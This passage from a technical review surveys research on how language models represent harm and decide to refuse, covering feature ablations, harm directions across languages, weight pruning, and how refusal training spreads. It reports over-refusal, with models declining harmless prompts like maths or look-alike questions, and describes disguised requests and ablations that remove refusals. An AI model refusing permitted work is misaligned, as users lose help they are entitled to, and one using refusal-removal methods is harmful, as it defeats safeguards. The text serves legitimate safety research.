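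Specific harm features can also stay active when refusal fails. Yeo and colleagues compared plainly harmful requests with disguised versions that the models answered. In Llama, the disguise reduced the refusal features by 40% but the harm features by only 10%. In Gemma, it reduced the refusal features by 73% and the harm features by 49%. Llama apparently still represented much of the harmful content even when it answered.

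A second study of the same two models, *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't* (Prakash, Yeo and colleagues, 2026), found that some features act as backups for others. For each of 861 harmful prompts, the researchers searched for a small set of features whose removal would stop the refusal. These sets contained 110 different features in Llama and 2,538 in Gemma. Some had labels related to harm and violence, but most had labels about programming or punctuation. The researchers suspect that these labels reflect the texts used to generate them, or that the features represent general grammatical structure.

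Many of the features that seemed necessary, 77 in Llama and 1,656 in Gemma, were not active on the prompts. Yet when Prakash and colleagues left these inactive features out of the ablation, the number of prompts on which it worked fell from roughly 600 to 372 in Llama and from roughly 280 to 103 in Gemma. They conclude that removing some active features causes inactive ones to become active and compensate. Alternatively, some of the inactive features may normally become active later, while the model writes its reply.

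Redundancy makes failed ablations hard to interpret. If a researcher suppresses a feature for infectious disease and the model still refuses requests about disease, the feature may be irrelevant, or a backup may have replaced it. Likewise, a model could normally use a general trigger and still refuse without it. An ablation that stops refusals is more informative, if it doesn't damage the model in other ways.

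### What remains when general harm is removed

*The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety* (Park, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) studies convergence differently, by separating the part of each harm that all categories share from the part that is specific to one. It covers 11 categories, ranging from child abuse and malware to political campaigning and personal financial advice, in Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B.

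They wrote 100 matched pairs of prompts for each category. One pair asks for a plan for a hidden indoor operation to grow cannabis or heirloom tomatoes, and another asks for help coding a virus that deletes files or a tool that backs them up. They kept only pairs for which the model refused the harmful prompt and answered the harmless one. Averaging the differences in activation at the last token of the instruction gave a harm direction v for each category. A further 100 pairs from all categories gave a general harm direction. With ĝ for the general direction at length 1, the remainder for a category is

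remainder = v − (v · ĝ)ĝ

The remainder is at right angles to the general harm direction at the layer where the researchers computed it. In the earlier example with three numbers, topic A shifted the activation by (2, 1, 0) and topic B by (2, 0, 1). Their average, (2, 0.5, 0.5), is the general direction. Subtracting A's projection onto it leaves (0, 0.5, −0.5). The first number is now zero, and the remainder only distinguishes A from B.

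Park and colleagues added each remainder to 100 harmless prompts. Most of the remainders increased the similarity between later activations and the general harm direction more than random directions did. The effect was usually largest when they added the remainder in middle or later layers, and it grew with steering strength. If the model computed general harm independently of the categories, a remainder should have had no particular effect on it in later layers.

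Suppose a later layer measures harm by adding up the positive numbers in the activation and ignoring the negative ones. The remainder (0, 0.5, −0.5) then adds 0.5 to that measure, even though it contained no general harm earlier. We would expect this result if specific harms converge on a general representation as the model processes a request.

The effect could have other explanations. The general direction is an estimate from 100 pairs, so subtracting it may leave some of the general harm signal behind, which later layers could amplify. Random directions are a fairly weak control, because they don't correspond to anything a model normally represents. Directions for harmless topics, such as gardening or tax returns, would help show whether the effect is specific to harm.

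### When a model judges harm but doesn't refuse

Park and colleagues also tested how the remainders affect behaviour. For judgments of harm, they used Zhao and colleagues' reply-inversion test, in which the model answers "Certainly" if a request could cause harm. The remainders for adult content and for hate, harassment and violence had the largest effects in all three models. Those for child abuse, physical harm, illegal activity and privacy violations had smaller effects, and those for the other five categories had little or none.

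The categories ranked in nearly the same order across models, with rank correlations between 0.89 and 0.97. For malware and fraud, the general direction may contain most of what makes the model classify a request as harmful. Hate and adult content seem to carry information about harm that the general direction doesn't include.

The remainders could also make the models refuse harmless requests, but the ranking of categories was less consistent across models, with rank correlations of 0.59 to 0.80. The adult-content remainder caused the most refusals in Gemma and Qwen but ranked fifth in Llama. Within each model, categories that raised harm judgments more also tended to cause more refusals. The table shows the clearest exception, from Qwen.

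| Remainder added to Qwen | Increase in judgments that the request could cause harm | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Hate, harassment and violence | 60.6 percentage points | 1.0% |
| Illegal activity | 5.1 percentage points | 7.1% |

The hate remainder made Qwen judge most of the harmless requests potentially harmful, yet the model almost never refused them. The researchers steered more tokens in the refusal test (the whole instruction and the template tokens) than in the harm-judgment test (only the embedded request), so steering fewer tokens can't explain why refusals were so rare. If a single level of general harm determined both behaviours, the hate remainder should also have caused more refusals than the illegal-activity remainder.

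But the difference in refusals is small. The percentages fit a test set of 99 prompts, which would mean one refusal for hate and seven for illegal activity. Park and colleagues also detected refusals by searching for stock phrases, which can miss some. They steered Qwen more strongly than the other models because weaker steering did little, so effect sizes aren't comparable across models. The evidence that harm judgments can rise sharply without refusals is stronger than the evidence that steering toward illegal activity produces more refusals. The harm-judgment result implies that Qwen's refusals depend on more than a representation of possible harm.

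### The same harm in different languages

If refusals depended mainly on particular words, the representations behind them should differ between languages. In *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, Kompella and Mahajan (2026) tested this in Sarvam-30B, a model for English and the major Indian languages that writes out its reasoning before it answers. They translated 100 matched pairs of harmful and harmless prompts into English, Hindi, Bengali, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam, and computed a harm direction for each language.

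The harm direction can't depend only on English words, because it is similar across languages. At layer 11 of the model's 19 layers, the cosine between the English direction and those for the Indian languages averaged 0.90. Among the Indian languages it averaged 0.95. Layer 11 also contained relatively little information about language. A probe identified the language with 40% accuracy there, compared with 99.6% at layer 1 and 17% by guessing.

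But the high cosines are evidence that the direction is shared across languages, not across topics. Every language had translations of the same prompts, so the directions could agree even if each combined several separate topic detectors. One could test both kinds of generality by deriving a direction from English prompts about weapons and applying it to Hindi prompts about fraud.

This harm signal can influence refusal. Kompella and Mahajan added the harm direction at layer 10 while the model replied to prompts in the Indian languages. The model then refused 65% of the harmful prompts it had previously answered, but only 4% of the harmless ones. Adding a random direction of the same size made the model refuse about 13% of the harmful prompts. Steering worked well in layers 5 to 10 and became much less effective after layers 11 and 12.

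The change in activation that accompanied an actual refusal was nearly at right angles to the harm direction at every layer. This change was small in early layers and grew until the last one. When the researchers added the harm direction at only one processing step, its effect on refusal words disappeared before the output. They had to add it at every step of the reply to produce refusals. In this model, harm seems to influence a decision that develops as the model writes, including in its reasoning, rather than directly producing an apology.

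The right angle makes it unlikely that the harm direction is just an early version of the words of refusal. But as with Park and colleagues' remainders, it doesn't rule out a connection between harm and refusal. These findings about timing come from one reasoning model, and models that answer immediately may work differently.

A harm signal shared across languages also doesn't guarantee equal refusal. Models often refuse harmful requests in English but answer them in languages with less training data. In Sarvam-30B, the parts of the network most associated with harm in English and in the Indian languages overlapped considerably at layer 11 but barely overlapped at the last layer. Kompella and Mahajan propose that this later divergence helps explain the gap. If they are right, a model can recognise the same harm in two languages but be better at turning it into a refusal in one.

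### Why shared harmful generation is different

Different harms could also converge in another part of the process, when a model writes a harmful reply. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* by pruning models, which means setting a small number of a model's weights to zero. Weights are numbers that a model learns in training and that stay fixed afterwards, whereas activations change with every prompt.

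They estimated how much each weight W helps the model write harmful replies with the score

W · ∂L/∂W

Here L is the model's loss on a set of harmful replies, and a negative score means removing the weight should make those replies less likely. They pruned the weights with strongly negative scores, except those that were also important for ordinary tasks. The pruned weights made up about 0.0005% to 0.001% of each model, or roughly 40,000 to 80,000 of the 8 billion weights in the smallest model they tested.

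Pruning greatly reduced harmful replies, even under conditions that would normally stop the model from refusing. It had a limited effect on most other abilities, with the largest loss in following instructions. Pruning weights chosen using only one kind of harm, such as malware, also reduced replies involving hate speech, physical harm and adult content. The sets of weights for different harms overlapped substantially but shared almost nothing with the weights for answering trivia questions.

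This is good evidence that models use some of the same weights to write different kinds of harmful reply, but it isn't evidence that refusals share a trigger, because a model writes harmful replies when it doesn't refuse. A model could have separate detectors for malware and hate speech, each with its own route to refusal, and still use the same weights to write both kinds of reply when neither detector triggers a refusal. It could also have one general trigger and use different weights to write about each subject.

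Orgad and colleagues also found that pruning the weights for either harmful generation or refusal left the other ability largely intact. Models with the harmful-generation weights pruned could still recognise harmful requests and explain why they were dangerous, although the researchers sometimes had to supply the start of an answer to prevent a refusal. Generating harmful content, refusing requests, detecting harm and explaining it relied on mostly different weights.

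The separation isn't complete, however. Models pruned to remove harmful generation also refused more harmless requests, including ordinary questions about financial advice. The researchers infer that some of the pruned weights normally suppress refusal. Removing them could raise refusals on any subject the model was already close to refusing, whether or not those subjects share a representation of harm.

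## How refusal training spreads to harmless queries

Refusal can spread to harmless requests that were never in the training data, even when every training example has the right label.

### One training step on one query

Suppose that a model represents each query as an activation h and is more likely to refuse when the score w · h is high, where w is a list of weights that training adjusts. As with a probe, the score gives a probability of refusing, p = 1 / (1 + e^(−w · h)). To make the model refuse a harmful query h₁, training lowers the loss −log p by moving w a small distance:

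new w = w + η(1 − p)h₁

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the size of each step, and 1 − p measures how far the model is from certain refusal. The score of any other query h₂ therefore changes by

(new w · h₂) − (w · h₂) = η(1 − p)(h₁ · h₂)

So training on h₁ raises the refusal score of h₂ in proportion to the dot product of the two activations, even if h₂ never appears in training.

Suppose each activation has four numbers, for sensitive content, topic A, topic B and polite wording. A polite, sensitive request about topic A is then (1, 1, 0, 1). If w starts at zero, p is 0.5, so with η = 1 the step has size 0.5. Training the model to refuse this request gives w = (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0.5). All three properties get equal weight because one example isn't enough to determine which of them justified the refusal.

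A sensitive request about the new topic B, (1, 0, 1, 1), now scores 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0. But a harmless question about topic A, (0, 1, 0, 1), also scores 1.0, and it shares only the topic and the polite wording with the training example.

A step of the same size towards answering that harmless question subtracts 0.5 · (0, 1, 0, 1) and leaves w = (0.5, 0, 0, 0), which responds to sensitivity alone. A step towards answering a polite question about neither topic, (0, 0, 0, 1), would be much less useful because it would leave w = (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0), so the topic would still count towards refusal. The table gives the scores in each case.

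| Query | After the refusal step | After also answering the harmless topic-A question | After answering the general polite question instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive, topic A | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Sensitive, topic B | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Harmless, topic A | 1.0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Harmless, topic B | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

In the last column, the sensitive request about B and the harmless question about A have the same score, so no threshold can separate them. The matched question separates them but also lowers the score of the original harmful request from 1.5 to 0.5.

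The example assumes that the model already uses one number to represent sensitive content on any topic. If it had a separate number for each topic, the sensitive request about B would gain only 0.5 from the refusal step, all from polite wording, and the matched question would then cancel that gain.

This is also a simplification because training changes the weights in every layer, which changes the activations, and because a reply is a sequence of tokens rather than one yes-or-no decision.

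### The same effect in real models

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, apply the same idea to language models. When a model takes one small training step on prompt x₁, the log-probabilities of its possible next tokens on another prompt x₂ change by approximately

−η · A(x₂) · K(x₂, x₁) · G(x₁)

G is the gap between the model's prediction on x₁ and the target reply, and plays the role of 1 − p. A adjusts the result so that the probabilities still add up to one. K replaces the dot product h₁ · h₂ and multiplies the gradients of the model's outputs on the two prompts, where a gradient lists how much each weight affects an output. If the outputs on the two prompts depend on the same weights in the same way, K is large, and training on one prompt changes the model's output on the other.

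Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, illustrates this with a network that reads handwritten digits. One step of training on a 4 makes the network more likely to call a 9 a "4", but hardly affects how it reads a 0. The formula is accurate only for small steps. To add up the effects of many steps, Ren assumes that the ranking of which examples influence each other most stays fairly stable. This held for most of training in the digit network.

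The confusion between 4 and 9 faded near the end of training, presumably because the data also contained correctly labeled 9s. Refusal training often lacks this correction because many datasets contain few harmless questions that resemble the harmful ones.

*Discern Truth from Falsehood* measures K during refusal training. The researchers trained small Qwen and Llama models on 20,000 ordinary instructions with answers from the standard Alpaca dataset and 1,000 toxic prompts with refusals. They tracked three prompts in particular, one about how hurricanes form, one about eliminating jobs at a company and one about "terminating" disliked people. The probabilities of refusing the last two rose and fell together. In the smallest model, the probability of refusing the hurricane question also reached about 10% in the early and middle stages of training.

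They then estimated K for 25 toxic prompts and 25 harmless look-alikes from XSTest, and for 25 ordinary Alpaca prompts. K was high between the toxic prompts and the look-alikes and stayed fairly stable throughout training. This fits the account of spreading updates, but the measurement is rough because it covers only the first token of the reply, a few likely tokens and some of the model's weights.

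It also reduces K to a single number for its size and discards its direction, so a high value means that training on one prompt strongly affects the other, but not necessarily towards refusal. The high K could reflect the shared wording of XSTest's questions rather than a shared representation of danger.

The best evidence that this similarity matters is that reducing it made a model refuse fewer harmless prompts. Before refusal training, the researchers added a short stage that pushed apart the activations of toxic prompts and harmless look-alikes at a middle layer, which substantially lowered K between the two groups. After the same refusal training as before, Qwen2.5-7B answered 71% of the hard OR-Bench prompts, compared with 34% without the added stage. Its share of safe replies to toxic prompts hardly changed (94%, compared with 95%). Putting the same look-alikes, with answers, into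 the ordinary training data instead raised the share of hard prompts answered only to 53%.

The extra stage changed the activations in many ways, so it doesn't isolate K as the cause. It also slightly lowered scores on some knowledge tests. The paper tries to prove that pushing activations apart must reduce K, but one step is invalid. The proof shows that an upper bound on K is at least as large as the similarity of the activations, then assumes that the bound is no larger than that similarity. The measured fall in K doesn't depend on this proof.

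### Whether the update favours refusal

Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, address the missing direction. For a harmless look-alike x, they define the model's preference for refusing as

m = log π(refusal | x) − log π(answer | x)

After one small step on harmful examples, m changes by about

η (g_refuse − g_answer) · g_harm

where g_harm is the gradient of the loss on the harmful examples, and the other two are the gradients for refusing and for answering x. If the harmful gradient aligns better with refusing x than with answering it, the step makes the model more inclined to refuse x.

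In Llama-2-7B-Chat, the gradients for harmful prompts aligned better with refusing. They were also very similar to one another and lay mostly along a few directions, so they would add up over many steps instead of cancelling out. The gradients for ordinary prompts were more varied and had little in common with those for harmful prompts.

Some of this gradient alignment may come from the replies rather than the prompts. Refusals tend to use the same few sentences, and two examples with the same target text will have similar gradients even if their prompts are unrelated. Comparing the gradients for refusing harmful requests with the gradient for refusing to give a pancake recipe would show how much of the alignment depends on the look-alikes' resemblance to harmful requests.

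Chen and colleagues use these gradients to reduce over-refusal while weakening safety less. When the model trains on answering a look-alike, they remove the part of the update along the main harmful directions. In the worked example, the harmless question (0, 1, 0, 1) minus its projection onto the harmful request (1, 1, 0, 1) is (−2/3, 1/3, 0, 1/3). A step of 0.5 away from refusal along this direction lowers the harmless question's score from 1.0 to 0.67 and leaves the harmful request's score at 1.5. The ordinary step would lower them to 0 and 0.5. Removing the projection therefore preserves refusal of the harmful request but reduces refusal of the harmless question more slowly. Chen and colleagues report up to 14% less over-refusal, in relative terms, than the next-best method, although their method also trains the model to separate the two groups' activations.

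### Testing the harmless parts of harmful requests

If refusal spreads through whatever the training examples contain, a model should learn to refuse the harmless parts of a harmful request. To test this, Xue and colleagues asked GPT-4o to list the harmless events in each harmful training query, then rewrite the query with as few changes as possible so that only the harmless content remained. For example, a request for steps to break into a locked filing cabinet and steal documents became a request for steps to access one and retrieve documents legally and securely. If GPT-4o wouldn't answer a rewritten query, they repeated the extraction.

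The rewritten queries keep the refusal cues, including the topic and phrases such as "Explain the steps to". Xue and colleagues also paraphrased each query at three levels. Level 1 may change the wording but keeps every entity, event and action, Level 2 may drop one of these elements, and Level 3 may drop any number of them. At Level 3, the filing-cabinet request is reduced to how to obtain documents safely from an office.

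Two models were trained to refuse the original harmful queries: a version of Llama-3-8B that other researchers had altered so that it rarely refused, and Llama 2, whose training replies began with a few agreeable words before the refusal. The table gives the percentage of harmless queries that each model refused before training, after training on refusals alone, and after training that gave refusals a weight of 0.2 and ordinary harmless examples the rest.

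| Query tested | Llama-3, before | Llama-3, refusals only | Llama-3, mixed | Llama 2, before | Llama 2, refusals only | Llama 2, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewritten query | 3.6 | 100 | 71.4 | 22.2 | 94.7 | 66.9 |
| Level 1 | 3.2 | 100 | 70.6 | 16.6 | 94.4 | 66.1 |
| Level 2 | 3.2 | 99.6 | 64.3 | 14.9 | 92.0 | 62.3 |
| Level 3 | 2.0 | 96.4 | 45.4 | 3.2 | 61.9 | 31.7 |

A model trained only on refusals may refuse everything, so the mixed training is a better test than the training that produced the 100% figure. With mixed training, Llama-3's refusal rate fell from 71% to 45% as the queries became less like the training prompts, which the dot product would predict.

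In Llama 2, part of the decline was already present before training. Subtracting the rates from before training gives increases of 45, 50, 47 and 29 percentage points, so only the loosest paraphrases were clearly less affected. Level 3 changes both topic and wording, so we can't tell which of the two the refusals depended on. Level 1 changes mainly the wording and made almost no difference, which suggests that exact phrases mattered little.

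Xue and colleagues also examined Llama 2's activations after training it on refusals alone. The harmless test prompts it refused had activations closer to those of the rewritten queries than the prompts it answered did. This is only a correlation, and the refusals may explain the similarity rather than the other way around. They read the activations at the last token, where other studies find that the model has already begun to commit to a refusal. Because this model refused nearly all the rewritten queries, a test prompt could resemble them there just because the model was about to refuse it too. Measuring the similarity before refusal training would avoid this problem.

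### Matched harmless examples

The worked example suggests that a harmless training question helps most when it differs from a harmful one only in being harmless. Xue and colleagues paired their rewritten queries with helpful answers to make 248 such examples, and compared these with about 22,000 Alpaca examples. The table gives the percentage of harmless prompts that the altered Llama-3 refused. GSM-8K consists of school mathematics problems.

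| Harmless prompts | Before refusal training | With 22,000 generic examples | With 248 matched examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koala, general requests | 5.0 | 57.2 | 21.1 |
| JailbreakBench, harmless half | 10.0 | 96.0 | 56.0 |
| GSM-8K | 0 | 95.75 | 0.99 |
| SQL-1K, database tasks | 0.8 | 99.1 | 5.4 |
| OR-Bench, hard subset | 16.8 | 99.9 | 59.2 |

In Xue and colleagues' own figures, all five refusal rates with matched data are higher than before refusal training, although they write that their method reduced refusals to below the baseline. On OR-Bench, the model still refused more than half of the prompts. In Qwen2.5-7B, which they trained the same way, the refusal rate on GSM-8K returned to zero, but the other four rates stayed above the baseline.

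The mathematics result is the strangest because 248 questions about filing cabinets, which don't resemble arithmetic, prevented refusals that 22,000 ordinary instructions did not. This may be because the harmful queries differ from Alpaca's instructions in source, style and length as well as in harm. A model could fit that training data by answering prompts that look like Alpaca's and refusing the rest, including mathematics problems. Matched examples rule out this shortcut because they are derived from the harmful queries and differ from them mainly in harm.

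Generic data doesn't always fail this badly. In *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, Llama-3-8B trained on a similar mix refused 41% of the same OR-Bench prompts, compared with 99.9% here. That study started from a base model rather than an altered chat model, and the two studies probably also weighted refusals differently.

Xue and colleagues tested whether harmless training examples need to closely match the harmful ones by using less closely matched examples. The model refused 21% of Koala prompts with the original matched data, 55% with Level 2 examples, and 60% with Level 3 examples, about the same as with Alpaca. A small set of harmless examples therefore has to closely resemble the harmful ones to keep refusals low. This is stronger evidence that matching matters than the comparison with Alpaca, which changes the number of examples as well as their content.

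Matched data also weakened refusals of harmful requests, as in the worked example. On one set of harmful prompts, the altered Llama-3 failed to refuse 8.0% of the time, compared with 1.4% with Alpaca. The gap was larger with reinforcement learning, at 25.3% compared with 8.2%. All these rates are approximate because Xue and colleagues detected refusals of both harmful and harmless prompts by searching for stock phrases.

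After reinforcement learning on generic data, the model refused no mathematics problems but still refused 98.5% of the hard OR-Bench prompts. Refusal can therefore spread to harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones without the model learning to imitate written refusals, though its spread to mathematics problems might require that imitation. The reinforcement learning also penalized the model for moving far from its original version, which could equally explain why it refused no mathematics problems.

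Developers can also have a model write the answers for its own matched data. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses harmless prompts with the role-play or hypothetical framing that people often use to get around refusals. The model replies to each prompt four times, and the prompt enters the training set if at least one reply isn't a refusal. The 8-billion-parameter model refused 17.5% of the time, and 91% of prompts qualified. If refusals were independent across replies, the model would refuse all four times on only about 0.1% of prompts, not 9%. The refusals must cluster on certain prompts, so the filter removes the prompts that the model refuses most reliably, where it most needs correcting.

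### The wording of the refusals

Kim and Kim found that the wording of the replies in the training data also affects how far refusal spreads. They kept the same 256 harmful requests and divided each reply into a refusal statement, such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request", and a rationale explaining what is wrong with the request. They trained separate models on different versions of the replies. The table shows how often Llama-3.1-8B gave real answers to harmless queries that resemble harmful ones, taken from XSTest and a similar set, OKTest.

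| Training replies to harmful requests | XSTest answered (%) | OKTest answered (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Statement, then rationale | 39 | 41 |
| Statement in the middle of the rationale | 58 | 52 |
| Statement at the end | 60 | 54 |
| Statement only | 48 | 44 |
| Rationale only | 71 | 60 |
| Rationale only, naming the requested action | 80 | 72 |
| Rationale only, in general terms | 66 | 60 |
| "Thank you for asking!", then rationale | 44 | 46 |
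| One of 15 varied statements, then rationale | 55 | 55 |

Training on rationales alone, instead of the usual format, nearly doubled the number of XSTest questions the model answered. The model still declined almost all harmful requests, but it explained the danger instead of apologising. Compliance rose from 2% to 6% on one set of harmful requests and stayed at 2% on another. Mistral-7B showed the same pattern.

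Placing "Thank you for asking!" before every rationale caused almost as many false refusals as an apology did, even though the phrase doesn't refuse anything. A fixed opening gives all the harmful examples the same first few tokens, whatever the request. The model can learn when to produce that opening from any property the harmful prompts share, and once it has written the opening, a warning usually follows. A rationale that names the requested action differs from one example to the next, so the model has to use the content of the request to predict it. The shared opening could also help explain why Chen and colleagues found such similar gradients for different harmful examples.

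To find which words the models relied on, Kim and Kim removed words from a prompt and measured how the model's uncertainty about its first token changed. They sorted the most influential words by hand for 79 XSTest prompts. These words carried the meaning of the question in 78 cases for the model trained on rationales alone, but in only 7 for the model trained on statements and rationales. In that model, the words merely sounded risky in 48 cases and had little meaning in 24.

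These false refusals don't depend entirely on changes to the weights. Kim and Kim also gave base models, without any further training, a prompt with five worked examples, two of them about harmful requests. Llama answered 52% of XSTest questions when those two replies opened with a refusal statement and 81% when they contained only a rationale. Weight updates can't explain this difference, so the model must have picked up the pattern from the examples.

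Finally, Kim and Kim tied the refusal statement to particular words. They trained five models on the same harmful requests, choosing a different word for each model ("drug", "kill", "money", "steal" or "shoot"). The replies to the roughly 51 requests containing that word began with a refusal statement, and the other replies gave only a rationale. They tested each model on 50 harmless questions for each word. Compared with a model trained only on rationales, compliance fell by 6 to 24 percentage points on questions for the chosen word and mostly stayed level or rose slightly on questions for the other words.

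This looks like a reaction to wording close to the training examples, though a fall of 6 points is only three questions. The "money" questions are an exception. Compliance on them fell from 60% to 42% in all four models whose refusal statements were tied to a different word, and to 36% in the model whose statements were tied to "money". Most of the fall therefore occurred without the "money" statements, so even this narrow training affected questions about another subject.

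## Training or removing refusal in one domain and testing the others

Kim and Kim tied refusal to single words and tested harmless questions. A more direct test for a general trigger is to train a model to refuse one whole category of harm, then send it harmful requests from a category not covered in training. If the two categories share a trigger, refusal should spread from one to the other.

### From harassment to chemical and biological harm

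In *Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas*, Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran this test on a model that had barely learned to refuse anything. They trained Mistral-7B, a small base model, on the ordinary instructions in the Alpaca dataset. This produced a "helpful-only" model, which follows instructions whether or not they are harmful. It gave harmful replies to 92.1% of 240 requests from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests.

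They then trained copies of this model on 1,000 more examples each, half of them ordinary helpful ones. The other half covered many kinds of harm in the broad copies and either harassment or illegal acts in the narrow copies.

The researchers chose a held-out category for each narrow copy to be as different as possible from its training category. They held out chemical and biological harm for the copy trained on harassment, and misinformation for the copy trained on illegal acts. Two language models screened 700 candidate prompts in each training category for overlap with the held-out one. They flagged two harassment prompts, which the researchers removed, and no prompts about illegal acts.

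A larger model, Hermes 3 405B, wrote the training replies. It started from the helpful-only model's harmful answer, then went through three rounds of criticising the answer against a written list of principles (a "constitution") and rewriting it. The researchers used four constitutions. Three came from ethical theories: consequentialism, which judges acts by their outcomes; deontology, which judges them by duties and prohibitions; and virtue ethics, which judges them by what a person of good character would do. The fourth described an assistant that is subordinate to humans.

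This gave 12 models, and each one answered every test request five times. The table shows the percentage of replies that a judge model rated harmful. Before this training, the helpful-only model's rate was 97.6% on the chemical and biological requests and 90.7% on misinformation.

| Constitution | All requests: broad training | All requests: harassment only | All requests: illegal acts only | Chemical and biological: broad training | Chemical and biological: harassment only | Misinformation: broad training | Misinformation: illegal acts only |
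|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consequentialist | 7.8 | 18.5 | 13.3 | 13.8 | 31.9 | 5.2 | 24.4 |
| Deontological | 6.3 | 22.8 | 10.2 | 7.6 | 36.7 | 3.0 | 15.2 |
| Virtue ethics | 4.4 | 22.0 | 9.5 | 8.6 | 44.3 | 4.1 | 13.3 |
| Subordinate | 15.8 | 35.8 | 19.4 | 10.5 | 44.3 | 24.1 | 28.9 |

Even the worst narrow model, which was trained on subordinate replies about harassment, had a harmful-reply rate 56 percentage points lower than the helpful-only model's. The rate fell about as much in the held-out categories. Training on harassment alone lowered it by 53 to 66 points for chemical and biological subjects, and training on illegal acts lowered it by 62 to 77 points for misinformation.

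Falls this large can't be due to chance, even though the held-out categories contain only 42 and 54 requests. The differences between constitutions are less certain, because the researchers trained each model only once and treated five replies to the same request as independent in their significance tests.

Refusal also spread unevenly. The models trained on harassment gave harmful replies to 13–22% of requests about illegal acts, but to 32–44% of chemical and biological requests. The models trained on illegal acts gave harmful replies to only 5–14% of chemical and biological requests, about as low as after broad training. However, the researchers had screened the illegal-acts prompts only for misinformation. One of the chemical and biological test prompts is about where to buy party drugs, and a training set about illegal acts could easily contain similar questions. The harassment models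 are therefore a better test of whether refusal can spread to a distant subject.

### What the narrow training taught

The training replies give moral reasons for refusing. When one of the harassment prompts asks for ways to ruin a coworker's reputation, the consequentialist reply cites the harm to the coworker and the whole team, while the deontological reply cites every person's dignity and rights. None of the four replies to this prompt opens with a stock apology, so the shared opening that spread refusals in Kim and Kim's experiments probably isn't responsible here. The reasons themselves might be, since one such as "intentionally harming innocent people is wrong" applies equally well to requests about poison gas.

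The content of the replies seems to affect how far the training spreads. All four harassment models trained on the same prompts, yet their rates of harmful replies about misinformation ranged from 9.3% with virtue-ethics replies to 51.9% with subordinate ones. The four rates should have been closer together if spread depended only on how similarly the model represents the training and test prompts. The virtue-ethics constitution has an article on truthfulness, and the virtue-ethics reply about the coworker appeals to honesty, which is relevant to misinformation. The gap may also partly reflect how much misinformation each constitution permits, since the subordinate model also did worst on this category after broad training.

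The narrow training also changed the models' stated moral views. The researchers asked each model whether it would endorse 360 statements about ethics. The helpful-only model agreed with 63% of the statements typical of deontology. It agreed with 96% after training on deontological replies about harassment, and with 32% after training on consequentialist replies. The training therefore taught something more general than when to decline. The researchers explain this by saying that the model adopted a persona it had learned in pretraining.

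Del Pinal and colleagues didn't examine the models' activations, so their results don't show whether harassment and chemical weapons share an internal representation. They also didn't test harmless requests, and a model that refused everything would get a perfect score on HarmBench, which contains only harmful ones. The judge counted a reply as safe if it changed the subject, gave a warning or offered only general information, so the falls in harmful replies don't necessarily mean equal rises in refusal.

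The answers about ethics are slight evidence of excessive caution in the broad subordinate model, which hedged or avoided taking a position on 58% to 73% of the statements in each group. The subordinate model trained only on harassment did so on 2% to 16%, so narrow training doesn't seem to have made it evasive in general. But these questions were about the model's own views, so they are weak evidence of how it would answer a chemistry student.

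The narrow models might also have learned to recognise hostile questions by their style. The harassment prompts all came from one collection of questions that people had written to provoke harmful answers, and the other training examples were ordinary helpful ones. Xue and colleagues found that a model can fit such a mix without learning what makes a request harmful. HarmBench's requests come from a different source, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

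One strength of the experiment is that it started from a helpful-only model, which had little machinery for refusing. A chat model already has some, and further training might simply make it easier to set off. The training also adjusted only certain weights in the attention layers and left the layers that process each token separately unchanged. The models must therefore have relied heavily on what they had already learned about harm, though this could have been one general representation or many specific ones.

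### Installing refusal for one category

Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) had the opposite aim in *C-Δθ Circuit Restricted Weight Arithmetic for Selective Refusal*. They edited under 5% of chat models' weights to try to make the models refuse more in one chosen category out of five: crime, hate, sexual content, unqualified medical advice and unqualified legal advice. Their results show in more detail how refusal spreads between categories.

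For each category, the researchers looked for the parts of the network that matter most to refusing. They ran the model on a harmful prompt followed by the start of a refusal, then on the same prompt followed by the start of a compliant answer. They ranked the output channels of the layers that process each token separately by how much each contributed to the difference between the two runs. Then they trained only the highest-ranked channels to strengthen refusal of harmful prompts in that category.

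They edited six models in this way and tested them on SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 harmful requests in 44 categories. The table shows the results for two of them, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-4B. Each column shows the models edited for one category, and each row is a group of test requests. Each cell gives the percentage of requests refused, first by Llama and then by Gemma.

| Test requests | Before editing | Edited for crime | Edited for hate | Edited for health | Edited for legal | Edited for sexual |
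|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crime | 88.3 / 63.9 | 98.3 / 92.8 | 95.6 / 85.0 | 96.7 / 93.9 | 98.9 / 85.6 | 98.9 / 92.2 |
| Hate | 76.2 / 65.0 | 95.0 / 92.5 | 86.2 / 83.8 | 95.0 / 91.2 | 95.0 / 86.2 | 96.2 / 93.8 |
| Health | 50.0 / 10.0 | 90.0 / 60.0 | 80.0 / 60.0 | 80.0 / 50.0 | 90.0 / 50.0 | 90.0 / 70.0 |
| Legal | 65.0 / 30.0 | 100 / 95.0 | 95.0 / 55.0 | 100 / 70.0 | 100 / 75.0 | 100 / 80.0 |
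| Sexual | 67.5 / 70.0 | 97.5 / 90.0 | 92.5 / 92.5 | 95.0 / 95.0 | 97.5 / 90.0 | 97.5 / 97.5 |
| All 44 categories | 75.0 / 54.5 | 95.2 / 86.8 | 88.4 / 77.0 | 95.2 / 87.0 | 95.9 / 79.1 | 96.4 / 86.1 |

In these two models, every edit raised refusals in every category. Editing Gemma to refuse criminal requests, for example, raised its refusals of legal-advice requests from 30% to 95%, while the edit meant for legal advice raised them only to 75%. In both models, the hate edit was the least effective of the five on hate. Out of ten combinations of model and category, there was only one, sexual content in Gemma, where the category's own edit worked better than all the others. (The figures for health are rough. They are all multiples of 10, which suggests that this group has only ten requests.)

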